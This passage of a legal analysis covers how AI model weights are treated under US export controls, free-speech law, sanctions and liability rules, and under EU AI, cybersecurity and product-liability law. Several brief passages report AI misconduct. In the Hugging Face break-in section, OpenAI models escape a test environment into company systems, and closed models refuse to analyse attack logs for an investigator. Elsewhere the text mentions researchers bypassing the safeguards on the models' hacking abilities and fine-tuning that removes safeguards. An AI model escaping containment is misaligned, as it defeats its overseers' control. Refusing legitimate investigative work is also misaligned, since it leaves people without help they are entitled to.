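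| Inference code | Covered as source code | Covered as source code or object code | Probably covered if programmers read it to learn how the model works |
| Weights | Uncertain, since the ruling is about source code | Uncertain, since the ruling is about code that programmers can understand | Probably not covered in an ordinary release, but perhaps in one meant for research |

Training code has the strongest claim to free-speech protection, because other developers read it to learn how someone built a model. Inference code has nearly as strong a claim. DeepSeek's, for example, sets out the model's architecture precisely, and programmers can study it without running the model. But the government may still restrict code because of what it does, as the court held in *Corley*.

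A government that wants to keep people from using a model has little reason to restrict the inference code, which other programmers can rewrite, or the training code, which isn't needed to run the model. It would restrict the weights, which have the weakest claim to protection. A developer who expects to challenge such a rule should collect evidence that researchers use the weights to exchange ideas, because Defense Distributed lost when it didn't provide comparable details about its files.

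## American export controls and release rules for weights

The First Amendment limits any American rule against publishing weights, and the United States has come closest to such a rule in its export controls. The Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain goods, programs and information abroad, mostly those with both civilian and military uses. The regulations define source code and object code, but the government put weights in a different category when it decided to control them.

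### Software or technology

The regulations cover commodities (physical goods), software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the regulations and publishes definitions of the three terms. The table shortens each definition and applies it to weights in a safetensors file.

| Term | Definition | Do the weights fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Program | A sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, perhaps after conversion | No, the file contains no instructions |
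| Software | One or more programs fixed in a tangible medium | No, for the same reason |
| Source code | A "convenient expression of one or more processes" that a programming system can turn into executable form | No, nobody turns weights into executable form |
| Object code | The executable form, after a programming system has compiled it | No, the computer executes the inference code |
| Technology | Information necessary to develop, produce, use, install or repair an item | Probably, since the inference code needs them to operate |

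Inference code and training code are clearly software, and a llamafile is object code that contains weights. The definition of technology also covers information in the form of "models, formulae, tables". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the word "models" in this definition back to at least 1996, so it isn't an explicit reference to AI.

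Weights fit awkwardly into the technology category because the bureau normally controls technology, such as the drawings for a military engine, based on the item it helps someone make or use. Ordinary inference code isn't a controlled item, so weights would usually need their own entry before anyone needed a licence to export them.

If a company in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign national there, the regulations treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Object code is exempt, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. An American developer could therefore give controlled object code to a foreign engineer on its staff in California without a licence, but might need one to share weights if they are technology.

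### Why publication usually ends the control

Most open-weight developers never have to settle which category their weights fall into. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online copy of the rule, the regulations stop applying to unclassified software or technology once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website is enough. A company may therefore need a licence to send a controlled file to one foreign customer but not to release the same file to everyone in the world.

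The condition concerns redistribution of the weights, not their use. Weights under the MIT licence easily meet it. Weights under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably do too, because that licence restricts companies that sell access to the model, not people who share copies. A developer who approves each download and forbids recipients to redistribute the weights would have a much weaker case for meeting the condition.

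The rule has two exceptions, for encryption and for guns. Files for making certain firearms remain controlled even after someone posts them online, if they are in a format such as G-code that is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The gun exception covers both software and technology, so officials don't have to decide which of the two a file is before controlling it.

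A similar exception for weights would be easy to write. A safetensors file is ready for a standard inference program much as a G-code file is ready for a machine tool. The Commerce Department could therefore control published weights without deciding whether they are source code, object code or neither, but a court would still have to consider whether the rule restricted speech.

### The encryption precedent

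The form of the code matters for encryption. *Bernstein* and *Junger* challenged the controls of the 1990s, which the government later relaxed in stages. A rule in the Federal Register (2000) conditionally released object code that was available free of charge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) then removed more of this code from the regulations altogether. The bureau reasoned that nobody needed permission to make such software public and that anyone could then download it.

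The current position depends on what the developer publishes:

| Published encryption software | Status |
|---|---|
| Source code | Outside the regulations, though the developer must notify the government of non-standard cryptography |
| Object code whose source code is also public | Outside the regulations |
| Object code without public source code | Still controlled, unless it qualifies as a mass-market product |
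| A free mass-market app without public source code | Outside the regulations once the developer has classified it correctly |

The last row makes the precedent a weaker argument for demanding source code. Bureau of Industry and Security guidance gives the example of a free smartphone app, which many people would use without seeing its source code.

If the government applied the main encryption rule to open-weight models, the outcome would depend on how it classified weights. If weights are object code and their source is the training code and data, DeepSeek V4 would remain controlled after publication, but Apertus 1.5 would not, because its developers published both the training code and the data. If weights are source code, neither model would remain controlled. If weights are neither source code nor object code, the encryption rule would not cover them, and the ordinary rule on publication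 would release both models from control.

The first reading would produce a strange policy. Export controls on weights are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign governments, and a government that has the weights already has those capabilities. Requiring the developer to publish the training code and data too would help that government build its next model. Published source code lets people look for weaknesses in an encryption program, but it doesn't make the program any less available abroad.

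The stated purpose of the encryption rules may be more relevant to weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* says the government controls this software because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not because of any ideas it conveys. Officials could likewise justify a control on weights by pointing to what a model can do.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

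The Biden administration adopted an export control on model weights a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, mainly restricted exports of advanced chips, but it also created the first entry for weights on the Commerce Control List. In the entry's number, 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, while software entries have the letter D.

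The bureau did not argue for this choice at length, but its description of AI is consistent with it. The introduction to the rule calls AI models "software programs" that carry out a series of mathematical operations, and describes weights as numbers that make the results of some operations count more than others. On this description, a model is software and its weights are information that the software needs, which is close to the distinction between instructions and operands.

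The bureau controlled weights and not the rest of the model for practical reasons. Architectures and supporting code are often public, or other programmers can work them out. Weights take months of training on thousands of advanced chips, and a model without them produces meaningless output. A thief who copies them can keep the model's capabilities permanently and more easily remove its safeguards.

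Because the bureau classified weights as technology, the deemed-export rule covered foreign employees, and the bureau had to exempt most of them. It exempted those who worked for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories. The bureau wouldn't have needed this exemption if it had classified weights as object code.

### How the threshold worked

The entry covered weights from training runs of at least 10^26 operations. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* includes the method for counting them. For each token, the forward pass, which computes the output, takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about twice as many. For N weights and D tokens, the calculation is

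```
Forward pass:   2 × N operations per token
Backward pass:  4 × N operations per token
Whole run:      6 × N × D operations
```

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained to test data filtering each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens. Training each one took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, or 1/4,400 of the threshold. A model that used a trillion weights for every token would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

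Developers who trained a model on another model's output sometimes had to count that other model's operations toward the limit. If a single model had generated more than a tenth of the training material, and this material was unpublished, the developer had to count the operations spent generating it. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training that model. A small model distilled from a large one could therefore exceed the limit if the large model was closed, but might not if its weights were open.

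Published weights were exempt regardless of how much computation was used to train them. The bureau knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and considered the best ones less powerful than the best closed models. It also thought that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks "for now", because small companies and independent safety researchers could use them. This was a judgement about the models available in January 2025, and the bureau promised to keep monitoring the risks.

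The exemption also covered models that other people derived from published weights, provided they added no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the training operations if that was more. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far fewer operations. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on 305 million tokens took about 1.3 × 10^19, roughly one two-millionth of the 2.5 × 10^25 limit.

Open-weight releases also affected the rule for closed models, because the bureau did not control a closed model's weights if the best published model was at least as capable. An adversary would have no reason to steal such weights. Each better open-weight release would thus have exempted more closed models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. With that gap,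 the rule would have covered a closed model for less than a year.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, that it was rescinding it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the Commerce Department's reason, that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

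The entry nevertheless remains in the regulations. The eCFR text for 12 August 2026 prints 4E091 in full, and the bureau's glossary still refers to it under "Model Weights". Mayer Brown describes the administration's position as a policy of not enforcing the rule. The announcement did not remove the text, so a company that exports closed weights is relying on the government not to enforce it. An American developer who publishes weights has less to worry about, because the entry would exempt published weights even if it were enforced.

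### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department went further than the Diffusion rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

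Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without a public rule. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited a danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. Another American company had told officials that researchers could get past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other public models had them too.

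The letter identified the two models themselves as the controlled items. It did not name their weights or source code, and it did not use entry 4E091. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time the department had treated a model in itself as controlled technology. The letter also did not identify any other item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use, although the definition of technology requires one.

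This choice of item causes a legal problem because the department had called models software programs in its own January 2025 rule. If a model is software that customers use in executable form, letting a foreign national in the United States use it isn't a deemed export, because the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. The department needed the model to be technology or source code, and remote use to count as releasing it.

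The second point is also doubtful, because people who use Fable send a prompt and get an answer but never receive the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

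The government's best reply is that access to a model may give away much of what its weights contain, because a foreign company could ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat the release of object code as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect because distillation often works better than decompiling, but nothing in the regulations suggests that ease of copying determines whether a release is a deemed export.

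*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. It also suggests that some outputs could count as technology. For example, the control list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", so a model's instructions for writing such a program might need a licence.

That theory would be nearly useless against an open-weight model, because controlling outputs works only if a company produces them on its servers. When a foreign user runs Kimi K3 on their own computer, the output stays there and the developer sends nothing.

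### What the order would have meant for open weights

The government withdrew the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again after what Lutnick called "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). One of Anthropic's customers had sued a week earlier, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

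None of this would have been possible if Anthropic had released the weights, because there would have been no service to switch off and the regulations would no longer have covered the published files. Anthropic had a weaker claim to the exemption for published material, because the public had access only to the models' answers and nobody outside the company could copy or redistribute the models. The Harvard Law Review essay still calls the exemption a plausible defence.

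A letter that arrived just before an open-weight release would be harder to resist. Unpublished weights are still subject to the regulations, so the department could claim that uploading them to a public website is an unlicensed export. The developer would answer that the regulations allow people to publish this way. The developer could also challenge the letter as a prior restraint, but would first have to persuade a court that weights are speech.

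Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether models that remained unrestricted, "including open weight models", had the same capability (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). They also asked whether his department had followed the interagency process required for new technology controls. A month later the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told another House committee that no such review was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

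The first question matters more for open-weight developers. The government acted because people could bypass the safeguards on a capable model. Anyone with a little technical skill can fine-tune open weights to remove the safeguards, so the same standard would count against every open-weight model with similar hacking abilities.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control only works on something that "lives in one place". This is right about published weights but not about closed models, since the June order stopped people from using Mythos and Fable. The order may also have made open weights more attractive. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence the day after the order and advertised that no border could cut off its users. Lawfare describes this and two other releases as responses to the order. Z.ai may have changed its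 advertising in response, but it must have trained the model before the order.

### Chinese models and American sanctions

The next dispute was about open weights themselves. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which one independent index ranked third among all models, and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Days before that date, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses.

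Uren doubts that distillation explains most of K3's performance and cites two AI specialists who agree, one of them an OpenAI employee. The American AI companies have a commercial interest in the matter. A source close to the administration told Axios that the leading companies or their allies lobby it every few months to ban open-weight models.

The Entity List is poorly suited to such a ban. It requires a licence for exports *to* a listed company, so it could cut Moonshot off from American chips and software. It doesn't prohibit Americans from downloading what Moonshot has already published. Cutting off supplies might delay the company's next model, but people who had already downloaded K3 would keep their copies.

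Financial sanctions could reach further, because they can prohibit all dealings with a foreign company. But the American sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and weights might qualify. The exemption covers materials that already exist, so it is more likely to cover a finished weight file that anyone can download than a hosted model's answers, which don't exist until somebody asks for them. A court could still decide that weights are a tool and not information, for the same reasons that count against treating them as speech.

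Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in that month showed what Americans would lose under a ban. OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the company's systems. Hugging Face wanted an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but leading closed models refused to process the attack commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, finished in hours, and didn't have to send sensitive data to anyone. Uren uses this case to argue against an outright ban, but also expects that somebody will eventually use a similar model for such an attack.

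China may restrict open-weight models before the United States does. Uren reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including new open-weight models. Chinese companies have published weights partly to win acceptance abroad, and the Chinese government has promoted AI as a global public good, but the government may be less willing to let anyone download models that can carry out serious cyberattacks. A restriction would affect only future releases, so DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 would remain available outside China.

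### Rules that depend on computing power or release

Other American rules apply to developers who train or release powerful models, however the model's files are classified. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Diffusion rule. It defines weights as numerical parameters that training adjusts, and it applies whether or not they are source code.

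SB 53 covers open-weight releases because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. Before or at release, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

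The law requires a large developer's framework to explain how it protects *unreleased* weights from theft, so a company that intends to publish a model must keep the weights secure only until release. Reporting incidents is harder for open-weight developers because they can't see what people do with the model on their own computers and may learn of an accident from the news.

Fine-tuning someone else's model doesn't usually make a company a covered developer, because the company must itself have used, or plan to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. Birch, the company in the GPL example that fine-tuned another company's weights, would have no obligations under this California law.

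New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law after amendments. Starting in January 2027, large developers must publish their safety plans and report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. These requirements apply whether developers publish weights or only sell access.

Both laws combine a test of the model with a test of the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for relying on the company test, so that laws cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This would exempt small developers and academics, who publish many of the most open models. But a small company could then publish weights as dangerous as a large company's without having any obligations under such a law.

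The federal approach has been voluntary, at least formally. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a process for companies to work with the government before releasing advanced models. The order focuses on benchmarks, early access and coordinated release, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future*. Officials can get access to models up to 30 days before release, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article describes the result as a licensing system in practice because the government has also used export controls and informal requests.

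An open-weight developer can give officials early access as easily as any other developer, but a staged release is harder. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and planned to widen access later. An open-weight developer could share weights privately with the same partners, but once it publishes them, it can't limit access again if a problem appears.

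Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three stricter proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | What it would mean for an open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
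| SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a report with the weights; report serious incidents; large developers also publish a risk framework |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours |
| June 2026 executive order | Release of an advanced model | Voluntarily give officials access before publishing |
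| FRONTIER Act | Frontier models | Take part in evaluations; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Get approval before uploading the weights |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier AI companies | Accept government evaluators inside the company; pay for certain harms the model causes |

A regulator with the power to block models could order a company to withdraw a closed, hosted model at any time, as the Commerce Department did in June, but blocking open weights would be effective only before they are uploaded. Regulators may therefore examine open-weight models more strictly and for longer.

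The MONITOR Act would be the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it would require permission before publication. Such a challenge would again raise the question of whether weights are source code, executable code or both, which the bill leaves unresolved.

### Liability for harm in the United States

American states also differ on when an injured person can sue the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness. They mostly agree that the defendant must have sold or distributed a *product*, which usually means a tangible object. Courts have long had trouble applying this requirement to information, and they haven't asked whether the information is source code or object code.

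In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It contrasted the book with pilots' navigation charts, which courts had treated as products. The court said software that fails to do what its designers intended might also be a product.

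A New Jersey case involved something closer to weights, a risk assessment that the state's judges used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime if released before trial. It assigned points to facts about the defendant, such as earlier convictions, and added them up, so the points were in effect a very small set of weights. A man released after such an assessment was accused of murder, and the victim's mother sued the foundation that had created the assessment. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that the assessment wasn't a product, because it was neither tangible nor distributed commercially. The ruling may not apply to a language model that acts by itself, because people had chosen the assessment's scoring system and could read it, and a judge made the final decision.

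In 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother had sued the app's maker over her son's suicide. This applied to claims about defects in the app's design, not to claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge was not prepared to call the model's output speech. She also let a claim against Google continue, on the theory that Google had supplied a component, the underlying language model. The case later settled, so no higher court reviewed these rulings.

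The component theory is the most relevant to open weights, which are useless until someone combines them with inference code. Under the usual American rule, a component's supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the final product and this made the product defective. On the first ground, the injured person would have to prove that the weights were already defective at publication, which is difficult if somebody has since fine-tuned them. On the second, a developer has a good defence if it publishes the weights and has no contact with users, but not if it helps a particular company build an app around the model.

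Publishing weights for free gives the developer some protection from product liability, which applies mainly to commercial distributors. But a free sample that promotes a business can count as commercial, so a university that publishes a research model is safer than a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service.

The MIT and Apache licences both disclaim liability, which may protect the developer from a company that downloads the model. They don't bind a stranger injured by that company's chatbot, because the stranger never accepted the licence. The stranger could also sue for negligence, which doesn't require a product. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that a careful developer would have acted differently, and that this would have prevented the harm.

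How a developer packages a model may affect the result. A llamafile is a finished program that people can run, so it resembles a product more than a bare weight file does, and a hosted chatbot resembles one even more. The draft SAFE AI Act would make these differences less important by holding developers responsible for a model's unintended actions against third parties.

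## European rules on AI, cybersecurity and product liability

A developer who uploads weights to a public website usually makes them available in Europe, so three EU laws may apply. The AI Act covers AI models directly. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and the Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products. All three are more lenient towards open-source releases, but only the AI Act defines what "open source" means for a model. The other two refer to source code, so a developer who publishes only weights has to work out whether the lenient treatment applies.

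### The AI Act's exemption

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), uploading such a model to a public repository for the first time can count as placing it on the EU market. The developer, not the site that hosts the files, is then the provider. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission enforces this part of the Act.

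The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 training operations as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained to test data filtering took about 2.3 × 10^22 each, so developers of many research models of that size have no duties under the rules for general-purpose models.

Larger models may qualify for the exemption in Article 53(2), the current text of which is in the European Commission's *Article 53*. To qualify, the developer must use a "free and open-source licence" that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its "parameters, including the weights", and information on its architecture and usage. Article 54 has a matching exemption from the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. Neither exemption applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

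| Duty | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their systems | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
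| Cooperate with the authorities | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | Yes |

The exemption requires neither training code nor training data, and it does not mention source code. The legislators named weights explicitly, so they did not have to classify them. Recital 102, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, refers to "software and data, including models" (quoted in Orrick's *The EU AI Act*, 2024). A model can therefore qualify whether it is software, data or both.

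This standard is much lower than the Open Source Initiative's, which requires the training code and a full description of the data. The consultancy inno3 calls the lower standard minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to replicate the model.

The European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains that legislators kept the copyright policy and summary requirements because an open-source release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set" behind the model. The policy must include a way to respect copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The template requires developers to name their main public datasets and the web domains from which they collected the most content. DeepSeek's technical documentation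 for V4, which describes the data only as public or licensed, would probably not meet this requirement.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley describes its changes as targeted, with later deadlines for high-risk systems and some new prohibitions. The Commission's online edition marks the amended passages, and none is in Article 53.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers whose models reached the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

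### Licences and payment

The MIT and Apache licences meet the exemption's conditions. The guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or redistribution, require another licence above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Kimi K3 would not qualify, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

The guidelines are more permissive about safety restrictions. A licence may forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't discriminate unfairly. Developers may also verify who is downloading a model. Apertus 1.5 might therefore still qualify despite its acceptable-use policy and gated distribution. The Open Source Definition, by contrast, doesn't allow a licence to exclude any field of use. The guidelines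 aren't quite consistent about limits on use, since another paragraph allows none except requirements to credit the developer and to share on similar terms.

They also describe open-source licensing as a practice that relies on copyright. If copyright doesn't protect weights, someone could argue that no licence for weights alone can qualify for the exemption. A court would be unlikely to accept this, because the exemption would then cover almost nothing.

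Recital 103 denies the exemption to developers who monetise the model. Examples in the guidelines include charging businesses for a model that academics get free, making users buy support, and offering the model only on the developer's own paid or advertising-funded site. Optional paid services don't count as monetisation, and neither does a premium version with extra features, as long as the model itself remains free and open.

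Requiring personal data can count as monetisation too, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure. A developer who uses a download form to collect email addresses for marketing could therefore lose the exemption even if the weights are free.

A developer can also avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. The licence would then no longer be open source, but the developer wouldn't need the exemption. Any company that nevertheless built the model into a system for the EU market would become the model's provider and take on the duties.

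### Systemic risk and fine-tuning

The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate other models. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which uses 49 billion weights at a time, would reach the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens:

```
10^25 / (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion
```

V4 Flash, which uses 13 billion, would need about 128 trillion. The largest open-weight models may therefore not qualify for the exemption. Their developers would have to provide the same documentation as developers of closed models, even if they published all their code and data.

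Publication also makes some systemic-risk duties harder to carry out. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, for example, but the provider can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines set an indicative threshold of a third of the computation used to train the original model. The fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment used about 1/1,800 of the original computation, so it would have needed about 600 times as much to reach that threshold.

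If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. A company above the threshold has to document only its own changes and summarise only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

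The Commission justifies this threshold by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk, which suggests that it expects providers to foresee the effects of smaller ones. Fine-tuning that removes safeguards takes very little computation, so the developer of a model with systemic risk should consider such fine-tuning before publishing the weights.

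### The Cyber Resilience Act and openly shared source code

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software that people install on their own machines if its expected use includes a data connection to a device or network. Article 3(48) defines free and open-source software as "software the source code of which is openly shared" under a licence that lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. The Open Source Initiative's *Openly Shared* explains that legislators added "openly shared" deliberately and that this requirement goes beyond the Open Source Definition. Software doesn't qualify if its developer gives the source code only to paying customers.

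DeepSeek's inference code easily meets this definition, but it is unclear whether weights are software at all. The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of "computer code". The European Commission's March draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) divides computer code into machine code, the instructions that a processor executes directly, and source code, the instructions and statements written in a programming language. The Commission approved the final guidance on 27 July. It also covers both kinds, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA* from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

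A safetensors file fits neither description. A pickle file comes closer because it contains instructions, and a llamafile is clearly software. The draft's section on source code doesn't mention weights. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission may address in later guidance how the Act relates to the AI Act.

Until it does, a company that publishes only weights, free of charge, could face any of these outcomes:

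| How a court classifies the weights | Are they open-source software? | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Data | No, because they aren't software | The Act doesn't apply to the weights alone |
| Software in source form | Yes | No manufacturer's duties unless it monetises the weights, but perhaps the lighter duties of a steward |
| Software whose source is the training code and data | No | All the duties of a manufacturer, if the release is part of its business |

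The manufacturer's duties in the last row could apply even though the company charges nothing, because a company can supply free software as part of its business. The rule that supplying software without monetising it isn't a commercial activity covers only open-source software. The company would have to assess the product's security risks, show that it meets the Act's requirements, attach the CE mark and handle vulnerabilities, usually for at least five years.

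That outcome is also the least likely. According to the draft, people need source code because they can't practically modify or meaningfully reuse software without it, but people routinely fine-tune and reuse weights without the training code. The definition of computer code better supports the first row, where weights are data.

Weights can still matter under the Act even if they are data. A company that sells an app with a model inside must assess the security of the whole app, including the risk that someone tampers with the weights.

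The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both use the phrase "placing on the market", but the Commission applies it differently to public repositories. Uploading a model for the first time can place it on the market under the AI Act, whereas sharing open-source code generally doesn't do so under the Cyber Resilience Act. A company that uploads weights and inference code together may therefore have placed the model on the market but not the code.

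### Manufacturers, stewards and dates

A company that publishes open-source software without monetising it may be an open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, not an individual, that gives sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use and helps keep it viable. According to the European Commission's website, a steward's main duties are to have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The reporting duties depend on the kind of support the steward provides. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking the rules.

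Uploading a model without maintaining it probably doesn't count as sustained support, but regularly fixing and updating the inference code may. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains that the final guidance doesn't clearly exempt organisations that provide only incidental support.

Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send them more detail, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The manufacturer must deliver its final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Jones Day (2026) notes that these duties also cover products already on the market. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Sorena's *FAQ item index* gives the same two dates for stewards.

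### Whether a weight file is a product

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not apply to DeepSeek's release of V4, which came too early, but it will apply to a company that builds the model into a new chatbot in 2027.

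The directive makes software a product however the maker supplies it, while American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. Under Recital 13, providers of AI systems are treated as manufacturers, but information isn't a product. The recital's examples of information are "media files or e-books" and "the mere source code of software".

The exclusion of information follows earlier case law. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

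Two of the possible classifications, source code and data, therefore favour the developer. The recital explicitly excludes source code, and it also excludes the content of digital files, which weights would resemble if they were data. Weights would be a product in their own right only if a court regarded them as software in a finished, usable form.

An injured person could argue from the directive's purpose that weights should count as software. Recital 13 describes software as "capable of causing damage through its execution". An e-book harms people only if they act on what they read, whereas weights can contribute to harm without anyone reading them, for example when a model controls a machine or deletes a user's files. Weights are executable only in the functional sense, but the harm is the same whichever file contained the instructions.

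The directive also counts "digital manufacturing files" as products, including design files for 3D printers. Some of these files only describe a shape, so the legislators were willing to treat data as a product when a machine acts on it. However, they named these files and didn't mention weights, even though they had done so in the AI Act the same year. Recital 97 of the AI Act also states that a model isn't an AI system, because it needs other components, such as a user interface, to become one.

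These points suggest that a safetensors file probably isn't a product by itself, though no court has decided this. A footnote in the March draft on the Cyber Resilience Act went further, stating that computer code itself isn't a product for liability purposes. Read literally, the footnote would exclude most software and contradict the directive, because the draft defined computer code to include machine code. The drafters presumably meant source code.

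This gives a developer limited protection, because the directive also covers components, which can be intangible. If a company builds weights into a chatbot and a defect in the weights makes the chatbot defective, the injured person may have a claim against both the developer and the company. The developer could respond that the weights worked properly and that the company's design caused the problem.

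### Commercial and non-commercial releases

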